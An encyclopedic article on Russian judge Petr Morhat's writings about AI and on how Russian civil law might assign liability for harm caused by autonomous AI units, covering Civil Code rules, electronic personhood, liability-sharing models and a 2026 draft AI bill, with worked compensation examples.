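# Petr Morhat's proposals on liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence

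## Morhat's writings and the Russian law on compensation for harm

Petr Morhat (also spelled Morkhat) is a Russian judge and legal scholar who has written since 2017 about the place of artificial intelligence in law. Part of that work concerns who has to pay when an AI system injures someone or damages property, on what legal ground, and from what money. Russian courts start from the Civil Code. Its drafters wrote the rules on harm in the 1990s with people, companies, cars and consumer goods in mind. Any proposal on AI liability either applies those rules to AI systems or changes them.

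### Career and works

Morhat sat on the Arbitration Court of Moscow Region during the years of his main publications. Russian "arbitration" courts are state courts for business disputes, not private tribunals that companies choose by contract. Appellate and circuit courts sit above the regional ones. The Judicial Department at the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation gives bankruptcy cases their own chapter in its yearly statistics on these courts, *Обзор судебной статистики о деятельности федеральных арбитражных судов в 2024 году* (2025). Morhat also taught at the Institute of Advanced Training of Kutafin Moscow State Law University. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Proceedings*, Morhat (2019) considered AI as a judge's assistant and as an "electronic judge", and still gave the Moscow Region court as his post. It is uncertain where he has worked since then.

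His first book on the subject, *Искусственный интеллект: правовой взгляд* ("Artificial Intelligence: A Legal View"), appeared in 2017 and runs to 257 pages. Two monographs followed in 2018. One covers the legal personality of AI units, meaning their capacity to hold rights and duties in their own name (113 pages), and the other covers intellectual property law and AI (121 pages). That year he also published a bibliography of the field and a syllabus for a master's course. His 2018 dissertation, for the higher of Russia's two research degrees, deals with the legal personality of AI in intellectual property law.

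Valery Grebennikov, a law professor at the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia, reviewed the two monographs within months of their publication. According to Grebennikov (2018), in *Искусственный интеллект в правовом пространстве* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Framework"), nobody else in Russia had yet published a book on AI and law. He reports that the monograph on legal personality covers competing concepts of it, their merits and faults, the consequences of adopting them, and liability for what an AI unit does or fails to do. His praise borders on flattery, which gives more weight to his main complaint that neither book offers concrete ideas about what the legislature should add to the law. He called this a substantial shortcoming, since Morhat had already persuaded his readers that new rules were overdue. He also noted a lack of examples from court practice.

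### What Morhat means by an AI unit

In *Совершенствование российского законодательства в части регулирования правового положения юнитов искусственного интеллекта* ("Improving Russian Legislation on the Legal Position of Artificial Intelligence Units", November 2018), Morhat used "artificial intelligence unit" for any carrier of an artificial intelligence, whether a system, an object, a device or an agent. The term covers both a trading program on a server and a delivery robot.

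The same article has his full definition of artificial intelligence. It is a fully or partially autonomous, self-organising system of hardware and software. The system may be virtual, existing only inside computers, or cyber-physical, which means that the software works through sensors and machinery on the physical world. It is not alive in the biological sense. Software gives it a long list of abilities, among them:

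- recognising and interpreting images, symbols and languages, and reasoning about them;
- regulating itself and adapting to changed conditions;
- gathering information and experience on its own;
- learning, including from its own mistakes;
- making decisions independently, creative ones included;
- testing itself with tests of its own design.

Contact with the physical world comes last on Morhat's list, and only for units that have the equipment for it.

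The words "not alive" in the November text may be partly a response to Morhat's reviewer, Grebennikov. His only objection to the earlier version of the definition was that Morhat had not stressed this point.

Other definitions from the same period are much less detailed. Elena Agibalova, a civil lawyer in Volgograd, collected several of them in *Legal status of artificial intelligence and legal liability in terms of application*, including one from the 2011 statutes of the US state of Nevada, which define artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour. Morhat's definition suits a discussion of liability better because it emphasises independence from people rather than resemblance to them, and the degree of independence is what makes the ordinary rules hard to apply.

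In his version, however, the "partially autonomous" condition is easy to meet, while the list of abilities is demanding and includes proving mathematical theorems and keeping the system in a stable internal state. Morhat does not state whether a unit must have every ability on the list or only some. This matters little for a scientific concept, but a court deciding whether a special liability rule covers a particular machine would need a more precise definition. Morhat himself accepted that a statutory definition had to differ from his scholarly one.

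### Why autonomy makes liability hard

In a hypothetical case, a logistics company buys a sorting robot that keeps adjusting its routes from experience. Eight months later, the robot takes a path that no engineer programmed and no employee selected, and it breaks a visitor's leg. The robot clearly caused the harm, but it may be impossible to find a human decision behind the injury. The developer only chose and tested a learning method, and the company only switched the robot on and followed the manual.

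The European Parliament had described this difficulty in a resolution of February 2017, which Agibalova sets out at length. Existing rules work where someone can trace the robot's act or omission to a particular human, such as the manufacturer, operator, owner or user, and where that human could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Both conditions are harder to meet when a robot learns from its own experience. Each such robot has a unique history, so even an identical model may behave differently, and its maker may be unable to predict what it will do. A 2016 roadmap for US robotics described the same problem as unplanned harm, in which an autonomous system performs an action that nobody programmed.

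Critics of the resolution thought the problem was smaller than this. According to Agibalova, they argued that damage by an autonomous robot usually comes from a technical defect, for which the manufacturer is responsible, or from a mistake by the user. The law can deal with both. But this argument does not cover the sorting robot unless every harmful behavior a machine learns counts as a defect. Much of the debate over AI liability is about whether it should.

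V. A. Laptev, Morhat's colleague at Kutafin University, approached the matter from the perspective of industry. In *Понятие искусственного интеллекта и юридическая ответственность за его работу* ("The Concept of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability for Its Work"), he observes that humans are gradually losing influence over the production cycle as programs take over control of robots. On that view, the sorting robot is an early example of something that will become common.

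### The Civil Code rules on harm

The relevant rules are in Part Two of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation* (1996), in the chapter on obligations that arise from causing harm. Under the general rule in Article 1064, whoever harms a person, or the property of a person or a legal entity, must compensate the harm in full. Liability is based on fault, but the burden of proving fault is reversed. The victim has to show the harm and who caused it, and the defendant can avoid liability only by proving that the harm was not his or her fault. A statute may impose liability without fault, and it may also make someone pay who did not cause the harm.

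The reversed burden of proof helps the injured visitor, since the developer and the logistics company hold the logs and the test records. But if both can use those records to show that they did everything a competent firm would do, the visitor gets no compensation under Article 1064. This defence may become easier the more independent the unit is, because a firm is not careless if it fails to prevent an accident that nobody could foresee. Article 1064 also concerns a *person* who caused harm, so where the harmful act began inside the machine, the visitor must first persuade the court that some person's conduct counts as the cause.

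One exception to the Code's fault requirement is Article 1079, which makes people liable for harm caused by activities that endanger those around them, such as driving, even if they were not at fault. They escape liability only if they prove force majeure or the victim's intent, or if one of a few other listed exceptions applies.

Another exception, in Articles 1095 to 1098, covers defective goods, work and services. Under Article 1095, the seller or manufacturer of goods, or the provider of work or a service, must compensate harm caused by a defect in design, composition or anything else, or by false or insufficient information about the product. Fault is irrelevant, and the victim need not have had a contract with the defendant. Article 1096 lets a person harmed by defective goods choose whether to claim compensation from the seller or the manufacturer. This is generous to victims by international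 standards, and perhaps hard on a shop that had no influence on manufacturing.

Article 1095 applies only where someone acquired the goods, work or service for consumer purposes and not for use in business. A family whose robot vacuum cleaner starts a fire can rely on it, but the visitor cannot, because the logistics company bought its robot for business. Much of the AI that might hurt strangers, in warehouses, hospitals and taxi fleets, is also acquired for business, so the article does not cover it.

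Article 1097 also sets a time limit: the harm must arise within the product's shelf life or service life or, if the product has neither, within ten years of production. Later harm still counts if the law required such a period and the maker set none, or if the buyer received no proper warning about what to do when the period ended. Counting from production makes more sense for a kettle than for a unit that downloads new software every month and keeps learning between updates.

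Article 1098 gives the defendant two defences, force majeure and the consumer's breach of the rules for using or storing the product. It provides no defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. In principle this helps the victim of an unpredictable consumer robot. But the victim must still show that there was a defect, and the four articles do not settle whether harmful behaviour that a robot learns after the sale counts as a defect.

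When several people jointly cause harm, Article 1080 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim may claim the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose the visitor loses 3 million roubles because the developer released the robot after inadequate testing and the logistics company ignored two warnings about it. The visitor can collect all 3 million from the company. The company can then recover a share from the developer in proportion to the developer's fault, which would be 2 million if the court puts that fault at two thirds. If the court cannot determine the degrees of fault, the shares are equal under Article 1081. The court may instead divide the liability from the start if the victim asks for this and it is in the victim's interest.

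The rule in Article 1080 protects victims if one defendant is insolvent and spares them from working out how much each defendant contributed to the harm. But the article does not define "jointly". A developer and an operator who acted a year apart and never spoke may each have contributed to an accident without having caused it jointly in the sense the article requires.

### Subjects and objects of law

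Each of these rules requires someone to pay, and under Russian civil law that must be a subject of law, meaning someone who can hold rights and duties. The only subjects are people, legal entities, and public bodies such as the state and municipalities. Objects of law are what subjects have rights over, including things, money, securities, the results of work and protected inventions. A dog is an object, however independently it behaves, so when it bites a passer-by, the claim is against a person or an organisation.

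Legal entities are a useful comparison because they are legal subjects that lawmakers created. Under Article 48 of the Russian Civil Code (*Гражданский кодекс Российской Федерации*), in its 2015 wording, a legal entity is an organisation that has separate property and answers for its obligations with that property. It can acquire rights and bear duties in its own name, and it can sue and be sued. It must also appear in a state register. None of these conditions requires intelligence, so a shell company with no staff can meet them. Even the most intelligent robot does not, because it owns nothing and is not in the register of legal entities. The property condition matters most to a victim, who cannot collect compensation from a defendant that owns nothing.

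Under the current Code, an AI unit is an object. Sergei Somenkov starts from this position in *Искусственный интеллект* (2019) ("Artificial Intelligence"). He treats AI as a thing with a particular function, but expects such things gradually to become capable of independent acts, including legally significant ones. According to Agibalova, most Russian writers on the subject prefer to keep classing AI as an object. She cites a survey at Kutafin University that asked about recognising AI as a subject and applying the rules on legal entities to it by analogy. 75% of respondents called the idea absurd, and 3% thought it promising and useful. The question combined two proposals, so some of the 75% may have objected only to the analogy with legal entities.

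The minority view has still received serious attention. In *Может ли робот быть субъектом права* ("Can a Robot Be a Subject of Law?"), Gadis Gadzhiev, a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, and Elena Voinikanis (2018) argue that civil-law concepts are flexible, so practical needs will decide which model of legal personality, and which distribution of liability, the law adopts. Gennady Uvarkin (2026) takes the opposite side in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems"). He argues that a person's autonomy is different from a machine's and that the law will not recognise systems of algorithmic computation as subjects.

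### The gap Morhat described in 2018

Morhat's article of November 2018 opens with a survey of the literature, which he found contradictory, fragmentary and superficial, with the Russian part especially weak. He saw no settled answer to two practical questions. One was who owns the works that AI units create, and he drafted amendments to the Civil Code to address it.

The other was liability, for which the article has no draft. Morhat wrote that legal scholars had not agreed on who should answer for the consequences of an AI unit's actions or inaction, on what grounds, and by what procedure.

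## Who should answer: developer, owner, operator or the AI unit

In the November article, Morhat did not endorse or rank the four candidates: the developer or manufacturer, the owner, the operator or user, and the AI unit itself. His abstract for another article of that year, in Legal Studies' *Contents of Issue № 04/2018* (2018), goes slightly further but leaves open who should be liable. He expected the growing independence of robots to force a review of many legal regimes, and he listed liability first, before taxation, reporting duties and intellectual property.

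Grebennikov's review of Morhat's monograph on legal personality mentions no preferred defendant either. Grebennikov was looking for concrete proposals, so the omission is some evidence, though weak, that the book has none. For now, the Civil Code has to supply the answer for each candidate.

### The developer, the owner and the operator

If the injured visitor sues the developer of the sorting robot under Article 1064 and can trace the injury to the developer's conduct, the developer has to disprove fault. This is difficult if a careful tester would probably have found the failure. For example, Dmitry Bakhteev, a professor of forensic science in Yekaterinburg, describes a credit-scoring system that approved every loan application in which the applicant's age was negative (Bakhteev (2024), in *The Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence Systems and Models of Differentiation of Legal Liability*).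 He points out that other training errors may not show up when the developer validates the system, which makes fault easier to disprove. For consumer goods, the dispute would instead be over whether the product was defective.

The case against the developer is stronger if the original program determines what an AI unit does. Bakhteev attributes roughly this view to several scholars and cites a 2018 article by Morhat on the AI unit as an electronic person. Bakhteev rejects the view because a developer who uses machine learning only sets a task and supplies data, and doesn't know what method the system will find. The view also fits badly with Morhat's definition of AI, in which units learn from their mistakes and make decisions independently, so Bakhteev may have relied on a passing phrase.

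An owner is not liable under Article 1064 merely for owning the robot. The visitor has to show that something the owner did or failed to do, such as skipping maintenance, caused the accident. Agibalova, following the lawyer V. B. Nagrodskaya, still looks to the owner or other lawful holder, because a robot that is an object of law has a limited, programmed range of actions. That reason is weaker when a robot extends its own range. Strict liability under Article 1079 would avoid the difficulty, but only if a court treats the robot as a source of increased danger.

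The operator runs the unit from day to day and may be the owner, a lessee or a contractor. To hold the operator liable, the visitor must link the injury to an instruction, a setting or a failure to supervise. If an employee made the mistake at work, Article 1068 of the Code requires the employer to pay. Greater autonomy helps the operator's defence, because the operator makes fewer decisions when the unit plans its own routes.

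These difficulties do not arise in every accident. Bakhteev discusses four situations that the lawyer I. A. Filippova distinguished for criminal law:

- someone made an error when creating the system;
- an intruder gained access to it and changed how it worked;
- criminals built it to commit crimes;
- the system learned by itself and chose the harmful act.

Bakhteev argues that only self-learning leaves doubt about which person is to blame. The same is largely true of compensation, although knowing that an intruder caused the harm does not help a victim who cannot find the intruder. English-language writers call the remaining problem a "responsibility gap". The term describes cases where it is hard to establish who caused the harm and to hold particular people liable. *Проблема «разрыва ответственности» за вред* ("The Problem of the 'Responsibility Gap' for Harm"; Melnikova, 2024) recommends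 the term for Russian law.

### The electronic person

One way to close the gap is to make the AI unit itself the defendant. It would then need the status of an electronic person, with some rights and duties. Morhat defines this term, but that doesn't mean he recommends granting the status. Grebennikov praised his definition as unique, and Morhat's article in Legal Studies surveys definitions by other writers, including foreign ones.

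The legal theorist E. V. Ponomareva drew up five conditions that a robot would have to meet to become a subject of law, and Bakhteev uses them to test present systems:

- it can exercise rights and duties independently and act lawfully or unlawfully;
- it can bear legal liability;
- it can make legal decisions;
- it has legal interests, needs and claims of its own;
- it has separate property.

In Bakhteev's view, machine learning gives systems enough independence to meet the conditions on acting and deciding. But they have no interests of their own and no property. The list of conditions is partly circular as a test for liability, because an AI unit must be able to bear liability to get the status that would make it liable.

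Evgeny Sukhanov, a civil-law scholar at Moscow State University, argues in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* (2026) that legal personality in civil law depends on having assets of one's own, whereas much of the debate over AI personality concerns whether AI has a will or consciousness. Companies qualify because their founders set property apart for creditors to claim against, which as a general rule also protects the founders' other assets. AI has no property, so Sukhanov concludes that its legal personality is impossible in principle. He suspects that the proposals to grant it personality stem from a wish by developers and users to shift their own liability for AI's unpredictable results onto the system.

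An obvious reply is that the law could give a unit assets or insurance cover. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution similarly suggested a compensation fund, a register linking each robot to the fund and, in the long run, electronic personality for the most sophisticated robots. Separate property is also a modest requirement in practice. Bakhteev quotes the civil lawyer O. A. Serova, who observed that many working companies have separate property only in name, though she thought it unwise to be as lenient with other artificial entities.

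The reply answers the "impossible in principle" objection, since a legislature that can create companies can also create robots with their own funds. It is a much weaker answer to Sukhanov's suspicion. Suppose the logistics company registers its robot as an electronic person and gives it 500,000 roubles, and the visitor's loss is 3 million. If the robot's liability replaces the company's, the visitor goes without 2.5 million and the company has limited its own liability to 500,000. The law could require the company to make up the shortfall, but then the visitor could simply sue the company. Insurance does not require legal personality either, because the company can insure itself against harm that its robot causes.

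Electronic personality would still have one advantage for victims, who would know whom to sue even when several firms had trained, updated and run the unit. But a rule that always made the possessor liable would give them the same certainty and be legally simpler. It would also avoid the question of what counts as one unit, which is not obvious when the same trading program runs on a thousand servers.

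*К вопросу о возможности признания искусственного интеллекта субъектом деликтных обязательств* (2020) ("On the Possibility of Recognising Artificial Intelligence as a Subject of Tort Obligations") likewise gives the danger to victims as the main reason against making AI a party to such claims (*К вопросу о возможности признания*).

Uvarkin also objects that a subject of law needs an autonomous will and its own goals and interests, and that skill at solving problems is no substitute. Money would not resolve this objection. He quotes S. V. Sarbash, who accepted that robots with free will and their own interests would be a new subject for civil law. Whether or not legal personality requires a will, fault-based liability is hard to apply to a robot without one. Under Article 1064 the robot would have to prove that it was not at fault, and Russian law has no standard of care for robots.

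It is also unclear what holding a machine liable would achieve beyond compensation. Having to pay damages gives a company a reason to test its next product more carefully, but would not influence a machine with no interests. Bakhteev doubts that even switching a system off would really penalize it.

Russian lawyers have mostly been sceptical about legal personality for AI, but the Kutafin University survey is poor evidence of how sceptical. Agibalova took the figures from a 2019 book by Nagrodskaya. She presents them as the views of scholars but does not give the number of respondents or explain how the university chose them. If 33 people answered, the 3% who found the idea promising would be one person. She also does not report what the 22% in neither group thought. The survey suggests only that the idea was unpopular among the people who answered.

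Attempts to legislate have not succeeded either. Bakhteev mentions the "Grishin bill", which treated an AI system as an agent able to exercise an owner's rights and duties in its own name. Nobody introduced it in the State Duma. The 2026 AI bill does not make AI a subject of law, which Sukhanov calls almost its only merit.

### What Morhat asked the legislature to do

In *The Concept of Hybrid Authorship*, Morhat called the status of the AI unit the point on which all the other questions about AI and law converge (Morhat, August 2018). Three months later, he advised lawmakers that, apart from his own amendments on intellectual property and the definition of AI, the law needed no further changes for at least the next two or three years. He expressly included legal personality in this advice.

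That advice answers part of the criticism from Grebennikov, who had asked whether the Civil Code should contain rules on the new kind of personality. Morhat's answer was "not yet". Whatever he thought of the electronic person as a concept, he did not ask the legislature to let victims sue one. Until at least 2020 or 2021, victims would have had to rely on the existing rules for claims against people and organisations. Morhat did not explain how those rules should apply to an autonomous unit.

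He made two exceptions to his advice to wait. He thought legislation was needed without delay on smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, and on liability for the military use of autonomous weapons equipped with AI. He had touched on both in earlier work but left them out of his scheme. Liability for autonomous weapons, the only liability problem he called urgent, has little to do with sorting robots, and he offered no draft legislation for it.

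The drafts that he did offer would have added two paragraphs to Article 1228 of the Civil Code, which deals with the authors of intellectual works. If a person makes a substantial creative contribution and AI only assists, the rights belong to that person. If the AI produces the work autonomously, without a substantial human contribution, the rights go to:

- the manufacturer of the AI system, by default;
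- the licensee, if the manufacturer has licensed the system or its capabilities to a person or company;
- where the manufacturer has released the system under an open licence, the person whose creative contribution was an essential basis for the work or, if there is no such person, the public domain.

The rule for open licences is awkward because it depends on an essential human contribution to works that, by definition, lack a substantial one. Perhaps Morhat was thinking of someone who supplied the starting material and had the machine do the rest.

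One could infer a liability scheme from this draft, although Morhat did not draw the parallel himself. If whoever gains from a unit's work should also bear the losses it causes, the manufacturer would pay by default, and a licensee, if there were one, would pay instead. A logistics company using the sorting robot under such a licence would own any protected work the robot produced and would pay for the injury to the visitor's leg. This is a reasonable starting point, since the licensee chooses where and how to use the robot, but it would free the manufacturer from liability even when careless design caused the accident.

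The parallel between ownership and liability fails for open licences, because leaving a work without an owner harms no one, whereas the visitor gets no compensation if nobody is liable. Ownership rules are therefore a poor model for liability, and Morhat may have had good reason not to use them as one.

Under Morhat's draft, the AI unit never receives rights in what it makes. It would have no royalties with which to build up property, so an electronic person under these rules would still depend on money from its manufacturer or user. On this point the draft is consistent with Sukhanov's objection, which came more than seven years later.

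The other amendment would have added a definition of AI to the 2006 federal law on information. Morhat's longer scholarly definition covers "fully or partially" autonomous systems, while the proposed statutory one refers to an autonomous complex of software, or of software and hardware, with an interface for people. If a later liability rule had relied on the statutory definition, the maker of a driver-assistance system could have argued that its product was only partly autonomous and fell outside the rule.

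### Sharing liability between developer and operator

If the AI unit cannot pay, the law has to divide the loss among people and organisations. Bakhteev tried to list every way of doing this when no human could have influenced the harmful act. He describes eleven models in the article, though he gives the number as ten in the abstract.

| Model | Who pays | Bakhteev's condition or comment |
|---|---|---|
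| Force majeure | Nobody | The system departed from both the law and its own rules |
| Collective liability of developers | Developers, for example through a fund | Developers were not discussing it; it would probably take a series of incidents |
| Compulsory insurance | Operators collectively | It would raise prices and might encourage people to use systems covertly |
| No-fault liability of the developer | Developer | No outside factor contributed to the harm |
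| No-fault liability of the operator | Operator | No internal factor contributed, or the system followed the operator's direct instructions |
| Limited no-fault liability | Operator or developer | Many countries require a person at the wheel of a self-driving car and presume that this person is liable |
| Joint and several liability | Either, for the whole sum | In a variant, the operator pays and then recovers the money from the developer |
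| Shared liability | Each pays a portion | Statute or the court sets the portions |
| Subsidiary liability | Probably the operator first, then the developer | It resembles parents' liability when a child cannot pay |
| Separate regimes | Depends on the class of system | Users could abuse a regime that depends on a system's settings |
| The system's own liability | The system | It requires legal personality, which he considers unlikely |

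Bakhteev uses the term "no-fault" loosely. He applies it to the operator's liability, but writes that this liability works only if someone can identify the responsible person and prove that person's guilt. The developer's liability, which he also calls no-fault, rests partly on a presumption of fault when nobody can verify that the algorithm and the training were sound. He also claims that drivers of autonomous vehicles usually pay the victim first and then sue the manufacturer successfully, but he cites no cases.

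The choice between the models matters most when one defendant is short of money. Suppose a court finds the developer and the logistics company equally responsible for the visitor's loss of 3 million roubles, but the company can pay only 1 million:

- With shared liability, the visitor receives 1 million from the company and 1.5 million from the developer, and loses the remaining 500,000.
- With joint and several liability, the visitor can claim all 3 million from the developer, who may never recover the company's share.
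- With subsidiary liability, the visitor claims from the company first and then collects the missing 2 million from the developer.

Of these options, joint and several liability is the best for the victim and the harshest on a solvent developer. Sukhanov favours it for parties who cause harm together, and he criticises the 2026 AI bill for instead dividing liability by each party's fault. *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm* (2025) proposes subsidiary liability. This protects the victim almost as well if the developer is solvent, but the victim waits longer for the money.

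Bakhteev thinks that no single model can suit every branch of law and every kind of accident, and that how much the operator and the developer pay should depend on the circumstances. This is sensible advice for a legislature with time to write separate rules for cars, medical devices and warehouse robots, but much less useful to a judge who has to decide the visitor's case under the present Code.

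## Whether AI counts as a source of increased danger

If the sorting robot is a source of increased danger, Article 1079 of the Civil Code requires the logistics company to pay for the visitor's broken leg, even though the company chose a good machine and followed the manual. Otherwise, the ordinary fault rule in Article 1064 applies.

### How Article 1079 works

The article applies to people and organisations whose activities endanger those around them. Its examples include construction work and the use of vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, nuclear energy, explosives and strong poisons. The list is open, and the Supreme Court gave judges a test for extending it in a ruling of 26 January 2010. An activity qualifies if it increases the probability of harm because people cannot fully control it. The use, transport and storage of objects with the same properties also qualify. Laptev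 points out that the court decides case by case whether an object qualifies.

Writers on AI tend to stress the lack of control. In *Правовые модели ответственности за вред, причиненный системами ИИ* ("Legal Models of Liability for Harm Caused by AI Systems"), Selivanova and Sarkisyan (2025), two civil lawyers at the Southern Federal University, call it the fundamental feature of a source of increased danger. But the test also requires a heightened probability of harm. Nobody fully controls a system that recommends films, but a bad recommendation doesn't injure anyone. The test also lacks a baseline for deciding whether the probability is heightened. For example, a delivery robot is more dangerous than an empty pavement but may be safer than a courier on a scooter.

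Whoever lawfully holds a source of increased danger, for example as its owner or lessee, is its possessor and must pay for the harm it causes. Laptev excludes people who work for a company under an employment or service contract, so an employee who supervises robots from a control room is not their possessor. He also distinguishes possessing a robot from using it, and suggests that a firm may remain the possessor of a robot it rents out. This is hard to reconcile with Article 1079, which names a lease as one of the ways to become a possessor.

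The Code's rules on vehicle hire are a better guide. The lessor is liable to third parties if it supplies a crew with the vehicle (Article 640), and the lessee is liable if there is no crew (Article 648). A robot that its vendor steers and updates remotely is arguably closer to a vehicle with a crew.

The possessor has several defences:

- The harm resulted from force majeure, meaning an extraordinary and unavoidable event.
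- The victim intended the harm.
- Someone had unlawfully taken the source of danger. The taker is then liable, and the court may hold the possessor liable as well if the possessor's fault made the taking possible.
- The victim was grossly negligent. This reduces the compensation. If the possessor was not at fault, the court may refuse compensation for property damage altogether, but not for injury or death.

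In *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm*, Dmitry Kazantsev rejects force majeure, the obvious defence for an operator whose robot did something nobody expected. If courts accepted this defence freely, Article 1079 would be useless for AI, because incomplete control is the reason for the strict rule. Kazantsev observes that most drivers have only a vague idea of how their cars work and are still liable for accidents. He adds that exempting AI would invite people to commit crimes with it.

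Selivanova and Sarkisyan are slightly more open to the defence. They treat errors that testing can detect and statistics can predict as an ordinary business risk. These include the "hallucinations" of generative systems, which are plausible but false answers. Only an event outside the permitted range of error might count as force majeure. If tests show that a robot misjudges one kerb in 10,000, for example, its operator could not call the next misjudged kerb an extraordinary event. This approach is sensible, though it gives whoever sets the permitted range considerable influence over who pays.

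The defence of unlawful taking suits a stolen car better than a hacked robot, because an intruder may control the robot for ten seconds from another country while it stays on the operator's premises. A court would have to decide whether the robot had left the operator's possession. Even if it had, an operator who never changed the factory password might still be liable alongside the intruder.

### Robots, software and Morhat's AI units

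It is uncertain whether Morhat would class AI units as sources of increased danger. Laptev cites pages 132–141 of Morhat's 2017 book for three approaches to liability in the literature. They place liability on the person who programmed the robot, the person who uses it as a tool, or the intelligent robot itself. These approaches concern who is liable and leave open whether that party must be at fault.

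Morhat's definition of AI emphasizes independence, so it would fit the Supreme Court's test fairly well. If every AI unit were a source of increased danger, a trading program would be in the same category as a delivery robot. The owner or other possessor would be liable even without fault, while the developer would usually face only a later claim from the possessor. Courts could reach this result without new legislation, so it is compatible with Morhat's advice to leave most of the law unchanged for two or three years. But he did not draw this conclusion in the November article.

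In 2019, Laptev wrote that intelligent robots and intelligent software are both obviously sources of increased danger, and concluded that Russian law already has the rules it needs. He names the developer as the second person liable, because the possessor often cannot influence or predict what the system does. He bases the developer's liability on Article 1095, but that article covers only consumer purchases, so in many serious accidents only the possessor would be strictly liable.

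Other scholars would put strict liability on the developer. Selivanova and Sarkisyan call this the most widespread view in Russian scholarship. On this view, the danger comes from the technology itself, so whoever created a highly autonomous system and put it on the market should pay if no outside factor contributed to the harm. However, Article 1079 makes the possessor liable, and a developer who has sold a robot no longer possesses it. A developer who runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it might still count as its possessor. Sukhanov may have had such cases in mind when he wrote that developers should count as possessors "under certain conditions", which he did not specify.

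Nikolai Arkhiereev, a commercial-court judge like Morhat, is more cautious. In *Civil Liability for Harm Caused by the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that courts can apply the rules on sources of increased danger, but only as a temporary measure, because AI systems act independently and their algorithms are unpredictable. This objection is odd because the rules were designed for activities that people cannot fully control.

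Arkhiereev's practical points about delivery robots, drones and driverless cars are more persuasive. People can steal them from the street, reprogram them or take them apart, so he wants rules on finding a lost robot, stopping it remotely in an emergency and returning it to its possessor. He also raises the problem of an ownerless robot that can still move. Article 1079 doesn't solve this problem, because there is no possessor to sue.

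One objection to Laptev's broad approach is that it could make a company strictly liable for its text editor just because the latest version contained a neural network. A program that sorts email or corrects spelling can make mistakes that nobody predicted, but so can a complicated spreadsheet. Physical robots raise less difficulty because many of them already count as machinery or vehicles under Article 1079, whether or not they are intelligent.

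Selivanova and Sarkisyan divide AI roughly by how directly it can cause harm. They would apply Article 1079 to autonomous physical systems that can injure people, such as robots, drones and driverless vehicles. For systems that recommend, diagnose or generate text, which cause harm only by affecting people's decisions, they prefer liability under Article 1064, with a presumption that the developer or operator was at fault.

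This is better than treating all software alike, but it draws the line in the wrong place. Selivanova and Sarkisyan themselves cite healthcare and energy as fields where AI could do enormous damage. A program that controls a power grid has no body but can still cut off a hospital's power, and a program that sets the dose on an infusion pump can kill a patient before any doctor sees the dose. A better test would be whether a person has a real chance to stop the harm. A diagnostic program whose suggestions a doctor checks would stay under Article 1064, while the infusion pump program would come under Article 1079.

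Another objection is that strict liability may discourage companies from developing AI. Selivanova and Sarkisyan list preserving economic incentives for IT companies among the aims of a good liability rule. Under Article 1079, however, strict liability would affect a developer that does not operate its own systems mainly through its customers, who might demand lower prices or a promise to cover their losses. Those demands would also give developers a reason to make safer products. It is unclear how large either effect would be, and a small developer might find even indirect liability hard to bear.

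### Article 11 of the 2026 AI bill

The Russian government chose a fault-based approach in its first draft of the 2026 AI bill. According to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI Law in Russia"), the draft appeared on 18 March 2026 and covered the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems. Sukhanov goes through the draft's Article 11, on liability for results obtained with AI, paragraph by paragraph.

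The article first provided that liability would follow existing Russian law, then made each party liable in proportion to its own fault. The developer of a model, the operator of a system or the owner of an AI service would be liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the harmful result was possible. None of them would be liable if they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent the result and had complied with the law. The draft also protected them if they could not have discovered a defect with all the reasonable care required by the operating conditions and technical documentation.

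Sukhanov objects that this contradicts Article 1079, under which fault is irrelevant. He argues that AI clearly meets the Supreme Court's test, and cites the bill's requirement that people take account of the likelihood of harm to life, health, reputation and property. This requirement is weak support, because safety rules for kettles also take account of the likelihood of harm, and kettles are not considered sources of increased danger. His conclusion is convincing for delivery robots but much less so for spelling checkers.

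His objection under Article 1080 is stronger because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Joint and several liability applies even where liability is based on fault, and Sukhanov stresses that this rule is mandatory and protects victims. Article 11 would instead have given the victim a separate claim against each party for that party's share. The conflict also matters legally because Article 3 requires civil-law rules in other statutes to conform to the Code.

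Article 11 might have left victims worse off than the ordinary fault rule, which makes the defendant disprove fault. Under the draft, someone had to prove what the developer or operator knew or should have known. The proof had to come through "investigative actions", a term from criminal procedure, but an injured pedestrian who brings a civil claim has no investigator to carry them out. The reference to technical documentation is also worrying, because developers usually write it themselves. A developer that described few checks could have argued that reasonable care required only those.

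The drafters' approach of liability in proportion to fault has some appeal, because a small operator that made a minor mistake would not have to pay for a large developer's negligence. Kazantsev similarly wants to divide liability according to each party's real influence on the system, and to grade it by risk. But the law can divide the loss fairly between the defendants after the victim has received full compensation, as Article 1081 already does.

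### A delivery robot and a cyclist

Suppose a restaurant chain operates delivery robots that another company developed. One robot swerves into a cyclist, who loses 2,000,000 roubles in medical costs and earnings. The developer had tested its latest update only on dry roads, and the chain had put off repairing a worn brake. The court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the chain.

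In a second version of the accident, the update was sound, the brake was new and both companies took every precaution, but the robot had learned by itself a manoeuvre nobody could have foreseen.

The table shows what the cyclist could claim under Article 1079, under Article 11 of the original bill, and under Article 1064 if the court decides that the robot is not a source of increased danger. The figures for Article 1064 apply if the two companies caused the harm jointly.

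| Situation | Article 1079 | Article 11 of the original bill | Article 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault split 70 to 30 | 2,000,000 from the chain, which can recover 1,400,000 from the developer | 1,400,000 from the developer and 600,000 from the chain | 2,000,000 from either company |
| Same split, but the developer is insolvent | 2,000,000 from the chain | 600,000 from the chain | 2,000,000 from the chain |
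| Nobody at fault | 2,000,000 from the chain | Nothing | Nothing |

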